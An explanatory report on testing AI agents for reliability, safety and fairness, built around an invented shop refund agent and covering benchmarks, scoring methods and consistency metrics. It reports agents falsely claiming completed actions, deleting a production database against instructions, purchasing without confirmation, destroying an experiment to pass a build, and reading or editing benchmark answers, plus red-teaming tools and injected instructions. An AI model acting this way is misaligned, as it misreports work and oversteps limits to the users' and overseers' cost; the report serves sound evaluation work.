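# Testing AI agents for reliability, safety and fairness

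## What an AI agent is and what its tests ask

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before it chooses again. Companies let agents answer customers, write code, sort job applications and move money, so a wrong choice can mean that someone loses a payment or an interview. To test an agent, a developer or an outside auditor gives it prepared tasks, usually in a copy of the real system, and examines what it did. Most of these tests assess reliability, safety or fairness, but the people who design them disagree on the boundaries between the three.

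There is no consensus definition of "agent", according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's technology regulator. Most definitions include some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

### The parts of an agent, and one run

The *model* only produces text. Its *instructions* are standing text from the operator that sets out the agent's role and rules. *Memory* is whatever the system keeps from earlier steps or conversations. *Tools* are functions the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself, and a *tool call* is a request to use one, such as a database query or a payment. The *scaffold* (some developers say "harness") is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the instructions, memory and tools and runs the loop.

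Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always means testing the model and scaffold together. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. A good score for the model therefore does not guarantee that every product using it will perform well.

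An agent's tools, more than its other parts, determine what it can damage. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something in the world, such as a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last kind grew from 27% to 65% of use, as measured by downloads. Downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, and software development dominates the sample, but the shift towards tools that can change things is clear enough.

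A running example will help. Imagine an online shop with a refund agent that has four tools: look up order, verify identity, issue refund, and pass to a human. The shop's rules say that the agent must verify the customer's identity before any money moves, must never refund more than the customer paid, and must pass any claim above $200 to a member of staff. The shop, its rules and all its numbers are invented. One run might go like this:

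1. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and gives the order number. The scaffold joins the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the customer's message into one text, and sends it to the model.
2. The model does not answer the customer yet. It produces a tool call, in a fixed format, that names "look up order" and contains the order number. The scaffold runs the query and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $60, nine days since delivery.
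3. The model receives the longer text and calls "verify identity". The tool sends a code to the email address on the order, the customer types it in, and the tool returns a match.
4. The model calls "issue refund" with the order number and the amount, 60. The payment system moves the money. Up to this point a mistake would have cost little, since the agent had only read and checked things.
5. The model writes a closing message to the customer. It contains no further tool call, so the scaffold ends the loop.

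A *run* is one complete attempt at one task. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and tool results. Other writers call a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript" or "trace."

### Why testers cannot just grade the answer

A tester can judge a chatbot by its replies, because they are its product. In the run above, the reply is the least important part. If step 4 sent $600 instead of $60, the shop has lost $540, even if the closing message is polite and accurate.

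Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both as agents that had seemed capable in their developers' own assessments.

The reply can also be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined how failed runs ended among 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, the agent's last message reported a completed action, such as a refund, that was not in the database. That is roughly one in ten runs when successes are included. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the current state independently, the share was 3% of failures. Advani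 sorted the messages by word patterns, which is crude, but human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Developers now look for false claims of success in their own models, so the problem is not limited to one benchmark. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the reports it publishes with its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6.

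A model can also decline a harmful request in its text but carry it out through a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) observed this in all six frontier models they tested. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that a refusal in plain chat did not guarantee a safe tool call when the models received the same request with tools available.

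So a tester should check the database as well as the agent's message. That catches the missing refund, but it can miss damage an agent does on the way to the right result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 trajectories from software, computer-use and science tasks. In one, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build worked, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

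#### Errors build up

Length makes all of this worse. Suppose a task needs $N$ steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is then

$$\Pr(\text{all steps correct}) = p^{N}.$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.99$, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this calculation only as a baseline, because real steps are not independent and an agent can sometimes repair its mistakes.

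Evidence from Rahman's team suggests that agents don't often recover from their mistakes. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and after that mistake the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of cases. A step was about 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong if the one before it was wrong, but the earlier mistake did not necessarily cause all of that increase. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that mistakes in such data are not randomly assigned, and a hard task can produce both the first error and the second.

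Results on longer tasks fit the formula only loosely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that mean success over ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33.0% that compounding alone predicts. But the ten-model mean stayed about level on very long tasks, at 52.1%, which steady compounding cannot explain. A tester therefore cannot work out an agent's success on a forty-step task from its success on a four-step one, and has to test the longer task directly.

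#### The same input gives different runs

The last difficulty is that a single run shows only one of the ways an agent might handle a task. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and in an agent an early difference changes what the tools return, which changes everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 trajectories from repeated runs of the same coding agents on the same tasks. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) traces the same effect in office software to choices about which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field and whether to retry a failed operation. On one of its tasks, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them could not reproduce it.

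So one successful kettle refund at the shop is weak evidence that the next will succeed, even if the next customer sends exactly the same message.

### Three questions about one agent

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 1,000 requests and the agent handles 950 correctly. The success rate is 95%, but the shop still lacks most of the information it needs.

**Reliability** is whether the agent does the job every time, even under ordinary disturbances such as an order database that times out or a customer who writes "I want my money back" and never uses the word "refund". The 50 failures could all be orders that arrived in two parcels, which the agent always gets wrong. Or the agent could have a one-in-twenty chance of failing on any order. In the first case the shop can send split orders to staff, but it has no such remedy in the second, because any order might fail. How much reliability is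 enough depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser's team remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant with that supervision but unacceptable on its own.

**Safety** concerns what harm the agent does and how bad it is. Of the 50 failures, 45 might be needless hand-offs to staff that waste a few minutes each, and five might be refunds to people who never proved who they were. A success rate counts them all the same. It also misses safety problems among the 950 "correct" requests, where the agent may sometimes have skipped the identity check and paid the right sum to the right person by luck. Safety also covers deliberate harm, such as a fraudster hiding an instruction to the agent in an order note.

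**Fairness** tests check whether the agent treats people differently without good reason. Suppose half the requests came from one group of customers and half from another, and 40 of the 50 failures fell on the first group. The failure rate is then 8% for the first group and 2% for the second, a difference that the 5% average does not show. That alone does not prove the agent unfair, because the first group may have bought more of the items that arrive in two parcels. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a good reason and what counts as treatment. For example, a customer who gets the refund after three identity checks has not had the same service as one who gets it after a single check.

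### Where others draw the borders

Published frameworks define reliability, safety and fairness differently, so a "reliability" result from one may include things that another leaves out.

Rabanser's team split reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety narrowly, as limiting how severe failures are, and leave deliberate attacks and value alignment out of scope. They score safety separately rather than averaging it into overall reliability, because 99% good behaviour could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

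Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability more broadly. They count policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as reliability failures, and they say a reliability claim must also hold under adversarial conditions. The fraudster's hidden instruction is therefore a reliability problem under their definition, but not under the one Rabanser's team uses.

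In health care, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry body, puts "Safety and Reliability" in one group and fairness in another. Its categories overlap too, because it lists success on the same set of simulated clinical tasks under usefulness and again under "Safety and Reliability".

Mohammadi and colleagues do the reverse, giving reliability its own category and placing fairness under "Safety and Alignment" with toxicity and regulatory compliance. This is defensible, since unfair treatment is a harm, but it may lead to fairness tests that don't compare groups. The survey's table lists awareness coverage, violation rate, transparency, ethics and morality as metrics for fairness, and none of them by definition requires comparing how an agent treats two groups of people.

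This report separates reliability, safety and fairness by what a tester has to compare. For reliability, the tester compares runs of the same task, with or without a disturbance, and compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. For safety, the tester compares a run with a set of rules and weighs the damage. Attacks belong to safety because this comparison is the same whether the agent broke the rules in ordinary work or because somebody tricked it. Fairness is separate because the tester has to compare the treatment of different people. A single trajectory can prove that the refund agent skipped an identity check, but proving that the agent skips the check only for some customers usually takes more than one.

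The same failure can still fall into two categories. An agent that omits the check in one run out of ten, for example, is both unreliable and unsafe. Fairness tests also depend on reliability tests. If the refund agent sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the same request, then a refusal for one customer and an approval for another may be due only to chance.

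## Building the test environment and the scoring

To test its refund agent, the shop needs a copy of its systems in which a wrong refund loses no real money, customers to ask for refunds, and a way to decide whether each run was right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides all three for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. Tau2-bench, which supplied the tasks for Advani's figures on false success, extends that work. The original *τ-bench* is a good example to follow, partly because other researchers have since found many problems with it that the shop can learn from.

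### Tasks and rules

Yao's team first wrote by hand a simple database layout, a set of tools, and a policy document that the agent receives as its instructions. They then wrote the tasks. Each task includes an instruction to a simulated customer and an answer key, neither of which the agent ever sees. The answer key lists the database changes a correct run makes and any figures the agent must tell the customer.

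In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The answer key contains one change, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64.

Most of the work is making sure that each task has only one right outcome. If the instruction doesn't say which card the refund should go to, the simulated customer may name different cards in different runs, and a correct run can then end with a database that doesn't match the answer key. Yao's team drafted each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trajectory, removed any ambiguity and ran the agent again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never solved.

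The tester also has to decide which rules the tools enforce and which are only stated in the policy document. In τ-bench the tools enforce some rules. For example, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules, such as the baggage allowance for each class of member, exist only in the policy document, so the agent can break them. If the shop's test copy of "issue refund" rejects any amount above the purchase price, the test cannot show whether the agent respects that limit. This is misleading only if the real tool would accept such a refund.

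Yao's team deleted the policy document and tested the agents again, which other testers could easily do too. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. Most of the retail tasks that GPT-4o could solve evidently needed little more than common sense, so a good retail score was weak evidence that it followed written rules.

Tasks can also come from real failures. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, takes many of its tasks from public vulnerability reports and practitioners' workflows. It keeps a task template only if the danger has one main origin, such as a planted instruction or the agent's own risky choice. This makes a failure easier to interpret.

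### Records

Testing an agent that looks up orders requires a set of order records. Yao's team had GPT-4 write code to generate records from an example entry, then fixed minor bugs by hand. The shop had 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders for 115 tasks, and the airline had 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations for 50 tasks.

Volume alone doesn't make the records realistic, because real records contain near-duplicates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) plants them on purpose. In one of its 201 tasks, a user asks the agent to forward a colleague's email about a plan, and the mailbox holds two emails from that colleague with the same subject. The agent should ask which one the user means. With only one such email in the mailbox, an agent that never asks would look just as good. (Fairness tests need a different kind of near-duplicate, the matched set, whose copies differ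 only in a signal such as a name.)

Missing records can make a dangerous agent look safe. garak is an open-source scanner for security weaknesses in language models, and its AgentBreaker component attacks agents that use tools. According to garak's *agent breaker* page, one model analyzes each of the agent's tools for weaknesses, writes attacks and tries them in conversation.

AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) summarises an evaluation of AgentBreaker that Red Hat's developer site published on 2 December 2026. The evaluation covered simulated customer support, travel booking and medical records. With a limit of 10 requests, 84.6% of the agents' tool calls were invalid, compared with 55.8% with a limit of 50. Missing patient or customer IDs accounted for 98.1% of the invalid calls.

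Those attacks failed because the tool had no record to act on, not because the agent resisted them. In the 50-request runs, agents violated policy 79% of the time when valid data came back. In one medical run, somebody posing as a doctor got a clinical note saved to a health record without a clinician's sign-off. A tester who counted every failed attack as one the agent resisted would have badly overrated these agents. Testers can avoid this error by putting valid records in the test system and giving the attacker IDs that match them.

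### The simulated customer

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customers. It receives its instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. GPT-4's wording varies from run to run while the database tools behave identically, which let Yao's team measure pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer can also call tools in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, because both sides take actions in real technical support.

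The simulated customer can make mistakes that count against the agent. Of 115 GPT-4o runs on retail tasks, 40 failed, and Yao's team traced four of these to a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction. In another run, the customer accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues suggest that real customers are no better and that agents should cope with them.

That is a fair defence of a careless simulated customer, but it doesn't apply to one who makes things up. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a joint Singapore–Korea test, describes a run in which the agent reported that it could not verify a booking. The simulated customer then confirmed invented details, and the rest of the run relied on false information. In another run, the customer ended the conversation by saying it would finish the booking itself. Neither run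 is good evidence about the agent, and a tester will only notice by reading some of the conversations.

The way a conversation ends also needs thought. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a test in which messages to the customer don't end a run. The agent has to send a separate stop signal, so a question to the customer can't end the run before the customer hears it.

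### Sealing the test off

Nothing in a test should be able to reach a real customer, account or website. Instructions to the agent can't ensure this on their own. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

The barrier therefore has to be in the network and the accounts. For the refund agent, that means a fake payment system behind "issue refund", a test mailbox for the verification codes, no production passwords and no network connection out of the test environment. The shop should check the barrier before the first run, for example by trying to open an outside website from inside the test.

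The agent must not have access to the answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that agents on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, could write to the benchmark's own test files, so an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. Data left over from earlier work can also expose answers. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where agents could read them. A tester should therefore restore the whole environment to the same starting point before each run.

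Live websites cause the opposite error, making scores too low. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its browser tasks used real sites. By the time Zhu's team examined them, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Using a frozen copy of a site avoids this problem, but the copy gradually stops resembling the real site.

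### Three ways to score a run

#### Checking the final state

τ-bench scores a run by what the agent leaves behind. After the conversation, software compares the final database with the one that the answer key produces, and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the two databases are identical and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if every required figure appears. Otherwise each is 0, so a run has to pass on both counts. The check is fast, it gives the same verdict every time, and a polite false claim of success can't fool the database half of it.

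This does depend on how much of the database the software compares. Zhu's team recommend also comparing the parts that should stay unchanged, since checking only the kettle order would miss a second refund on somebody else's order.

The check also doesn't cover the steps the agent took. Yao's team acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

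In one run of the $60 kettle task, the customer writes in with the order number, and the agent looks up the order and calls "issue refund" for $60 without calling "verify identity". The customer happens to be the buyer, but the agent would also have paid a thief who had found the order number on a discarded box. The run still passes because the order record contains one refund of $60, as the answer key requires.

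#### Checking the trajectory

The shop can catch the missing step by turning its rule into a test on the log of tool calls. The test passes only if, before every refund, an identity check on the same order returned a match. The table shows the results of both methods on three runs.

| What the agent did | Final-state check | Trajectory check for the identity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity, refunded $60 | Pass | Pass |
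| Refunded $60 without verifying identity | Pass | Fail |
| Verified identity, announced a refund, never issued it | Fail | Pass |

As the last row shows, an agent that does nothing breaks very few rules, so a trajectory check can't replace a check of the database.

*GroundEval* (2026) extends the idea to what an agent read before it answered. For each task, the tester lists the checks the agent must make, the evidence it may use and the records it may open, and ordinary software scores the log. An agent fails on access if it answers an engineer's question from a customer record that only sales staff may see, even if the answer is correct. It fails on coverage if it reports that an incident was never reviewed after searching only one of the places where the review could be, even if there was no review.

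A trajectory check covers only the rules that someone wrote down. It can also be too strict. If the key requires "look up order" before "verify identity", the check will fail an agent that did them in the opposite order, even if this caused no harm. Some rules also depend on what a message means. The log records that a refund followed a message from the customer, but someone has to read the message to know whether the customer agreed to the refund.

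#### Using another model as the judge

An LLM judge is a language model that reads all or part of the run and grades it against written criteria. It can assess whether the customer agreed or whether the agent explained a refusal accurately, but it tends to pass runs that only appear successful.

Advani tested how well five judge models, with several prompts, could tell false successes from true ones in tau2-bench. He measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, where an agent signals completion through a database entry and writes no closing message, the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures. They scored between 0.18 and 0.30, worse than guessing. Long sequences of tool calls seem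 to have misled them, whether or not the calls had changed anything.

The AgentBreaker evaluation found much the same. According to AI in Testing Daily, a judge running on the model Gemma 4 31B disagreed with the database in 668 of 1,237 evaluations, or 54%. This may be partly because the judge does not receive the database. According to garak's documentation, the inputs to the step that verifies an attack are the agent's output text, the target tool, the suspected weakness and the attack prompt.

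Judges do much better in some settings. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges of agents that operate phones, and the best one was 88% to 95% accurate on each of five benchmarks. Many of the remaining errors involved changes that no screenshot showed, such as a deleted database item. In the Singapore–Korea test, the judge largely agreed with human graders. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that judges work best on narrow, factual criteria. "Did the agent state the refund amount?" is therefore a better question for a judge than "Did the agent handle this well?"

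If a judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions for real customers, does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let $q$ be the share of runs that the judge flags as bad, $s$ the share of truly bad runs that it catches, and $f$ the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The estimated true share of bad runs is

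$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the shop's judge flags 6% of runs. Staff grade a sample by hand and find that the judge catches only 30% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The estimated share of bad runs is then $(0.06 - 0.01)/(0.30 - 0.01)$, or about 17%, nearly three times the flagged rate.

The shop can't measure $s$ once and reuse it, however. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three judges assess software patches from many agents and compared their verdicts with the results of running tests. On average the judges accepted 37%, 59% and 61% of the patches that failed the tests. They accepted a larger share of the failing patches from stronger agents, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.90. Perhaps better agents make more convincing mistakes. Whatever the cause, an unchanged judge will exaggerate the improvement from one version of an agent to the next,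 so each new version needs its own hand-graded sample.

A sensible test of the refund agent would check the database to see whether the right money moved, and the log to see whether the identity check came before the refund. The judge would handle only the questions that require interpreting text.

### Testing the test

Checking the database can still produce wrong scores if the answer key has errors. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 without these errors.

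Accuracy rose in every case on the clean tasks. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success, also improved much. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident in a correct answer. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that an agent that gives the same right answer five times against a wrong key is marked wrong all five times, which still counts as consistent.

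Zhu and colleagues exposed another flaw in the airline tasks by testing an agent that does nothing. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent passed all of these tasks, and its 38% score was higher than the GPT-4o agent's 35%. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks in the later tau2-bench and found the same flaw in 24 of them, all airline tasks, where the check cannot distinguish a correct run from an agent doing nothing.

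The required figures can be wrong too. In a tau2-bench case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every expected tool call, left the database in the correct state and correctly answered $708. It failed because the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

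τ-bench is not unusually bad. Zhu's team assessed ten popular agent benchmarks on two requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and a passing score should mean that it really solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks violated the first requirement and seven the second.

Several of these faults would have shown up in an afternoon. Before testing any real agent, the shop can run three fake ones:

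- An agent that does nothing should fail every task. Where refusal is the right answer, the key should also require something positive, such as looking up the order and telling the customer why.
- A script that carries out the answer key should pass every task. When the *Veritas* team tried this on 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of them in their environment.
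- A script that gets one detail wrong, such as the amount or the order number, should fail.

Repairing faulty tasks can change scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates before and after maintainers corrected tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Averaged over all the agents, success rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 67% on another. On a typesetting task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the broken version had accepted wrong outputs. Anyone who repairs a test therefore has to rerun the old agent on it before comparing that agent's score with a new agent's.

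## Testing whether the agent gives the same result each time

Once the shop has a sound test, it can give its agent the cracked-kettle task many times. Suppose the agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten. That may be good enough if a member of staff reviews each refund and can ask for another try, but not if the agent sends the money straight to the customer. Testers use a separate metric for each situation.

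### At least one success, or nothing but successes

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) trace *pass@k* to work by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and *pass^k* to τ-bench.

If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k equals $p^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, however, only that $c$ runs out of $n$ succeeded. The standard estimates are

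$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{k}} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success, and the second is the share that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Every group of five contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1.

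The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.33. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method gives too high a result on average, because a lucky batch of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it.

Both estimates also assume that earlier runs don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. If the first run's refund stays in the database, the second run starts with an order that the shop has already refunded, which is a different task.

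A tester computes the metric for each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on nine of them and never on the tenth. Both agents succeed 90% of the time overall, but only B gives the same result each time it repeats a task.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
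| Agent B | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Agent B is much easier to work with, like the agent that failed only on split orders. Agent A has a less than 50% chance of completing eight runs of the same task without a mistake. Computing $0.9^8$ from the 90% average alone would give 0.43 as that chance for both agents.

Real agents fall between the two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, 20 times each. With 20 runs, pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

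| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on average success and by thirty points on success every time. Kimi-K3's pass^20 is 17.6%, but it would be practically zero if its successes were spread evenly across tasks, like agent A's, so the model handles some tasks dependably. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but a company that read only that figure would badly overestimate what the model could do unattended.

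Some failures are systematic, and retrying won't fix them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached 0.111. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

### Consistency in outcome, route and cost

A low pass^k can mean that an agent rarely succeeds or that it succeeds inconsistently. Rabanser and colleagues defined four metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure consistency separately from how often the agent succeeds.

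*Outcome consistency* starts from $\hat p_t$, the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$, and gives that task the score

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

The agent's overall score, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these task scores.

A task scores 0 if the runs split evenly between success and failure, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Agent A's true score is 0.64 and agent B's is 1.

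The team's first version of this formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The team corrected the formula after four readers noticed the error, so outcome-consistency figures from the early preprint are not comparable with current ones.

The corrected formula still flatters an agent when there are few runs. Take a task with $p = 0.5$, where the true score is 0, and run it five times. Five runs can't split evenly. They split three to two with probability 0.625, four to one with probability 0.3125, and all go the same way with probability 0.0625. The expected score is

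$$0.625 \times 0.04 + 0.3125 \times 0.36 + 0.0625 \times 1 = 0.2.$$

In general, using $n$ runs inflates a task's expected score by $4p(1-p)/n$. The Princeton team reasonably chose the formula for $C_{\text{out}}$ to describe the runs they observed. A tester who wants to know about future runs can use $(nC_{\text{out}}-1)/(n-1)$, which removes the inflation if the runs are independent.

Two more metrics compare the routes that an agent took. The first looks at the *mix of actions*. For each run, the tester works out what share of the actions were order lookups, identity checks and so on, and then compares every pair of runs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two mixes $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, this is

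$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a P_a\log_2\frac{P_a}{M_a} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q_a\log_2\frac{Q_a}{M_a},$$

where the sums go over the types of action. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence.

The second compares the *order of actions* across runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and again subtracts the average from 1.

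Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and issues the refund in one run, but verifies the customer before looking up the order in another. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits across three steps, so the order score is 0.33. If a third run differs from the first only by an extra lookup at the start, its mix score against the first is 0.98 and its order score is 0.75.

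The last metric, *resource consistency*, measures how much the agent's use of resources such as money, time and API calls varies between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. If the average of these ratios is $v$, the score is $e^{-v}$. An agent with an average ratio of 0.2 scores 0.82.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent ran each task five times.

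The team set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't let users change this setting, so those ran at their defaults. Even at zero, results can differ between runs, because rounding in the hardware depends partly on what else the server is processing. The team acknowledge that agents which need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less consistent than these results suggest.

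The researchers also had to stop some agents from cheating on GAIA. The Princeton dashboard reports that agents could access a file containing the answers, and that many went directly to public websites that hosted a copy.

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness (to changed wording and broken tools) and predictability (how well the agent's confidence matches its results). In the dashboard's combined results for both benchmarks, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

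Some of that contrast comes from how the team constructed the score. All 15 agents already have between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so a third of the score has very little room to rise. Outcome consistency also gives full marks for failing every time, which means that a hopeless agent starts high. The dashboard's pages for single models, including Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, give these results for the airline tasks:

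| Model | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 | 0.840 |

Claude 3 Haiku happens to fail exactly as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds. The metric treats success and failure alike, so the two models' outcome scores are directly comparable. Claude 3 Haiku fails almost as consistently as GPT-5.5 succeeds, so their scores are close even though no shop would consider the models similar.

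The same thing happens on GAIA. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for it, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has the same outcome consistency (0.84) as the three agents at the top of the reliability ranking, whose accuracies are between 68.5% and 79.2%. An agent that succeeds in only 12.9% of runs can't score below 0.55, however erratic it is, because most of its runs fail and so have the same outcome.

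This matters for one of the study's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. That may well explain the differences in how agents approach a task, but small models' outcomes could also be consistent because they fail more tasks every time. The team suggests this for hard GAIA tasks, where some agents became more consistent as their accuracy dropped. Testers should therefore always read outcome consistency alongside accuracy. pass^k avoids the problem because it counts only successes.

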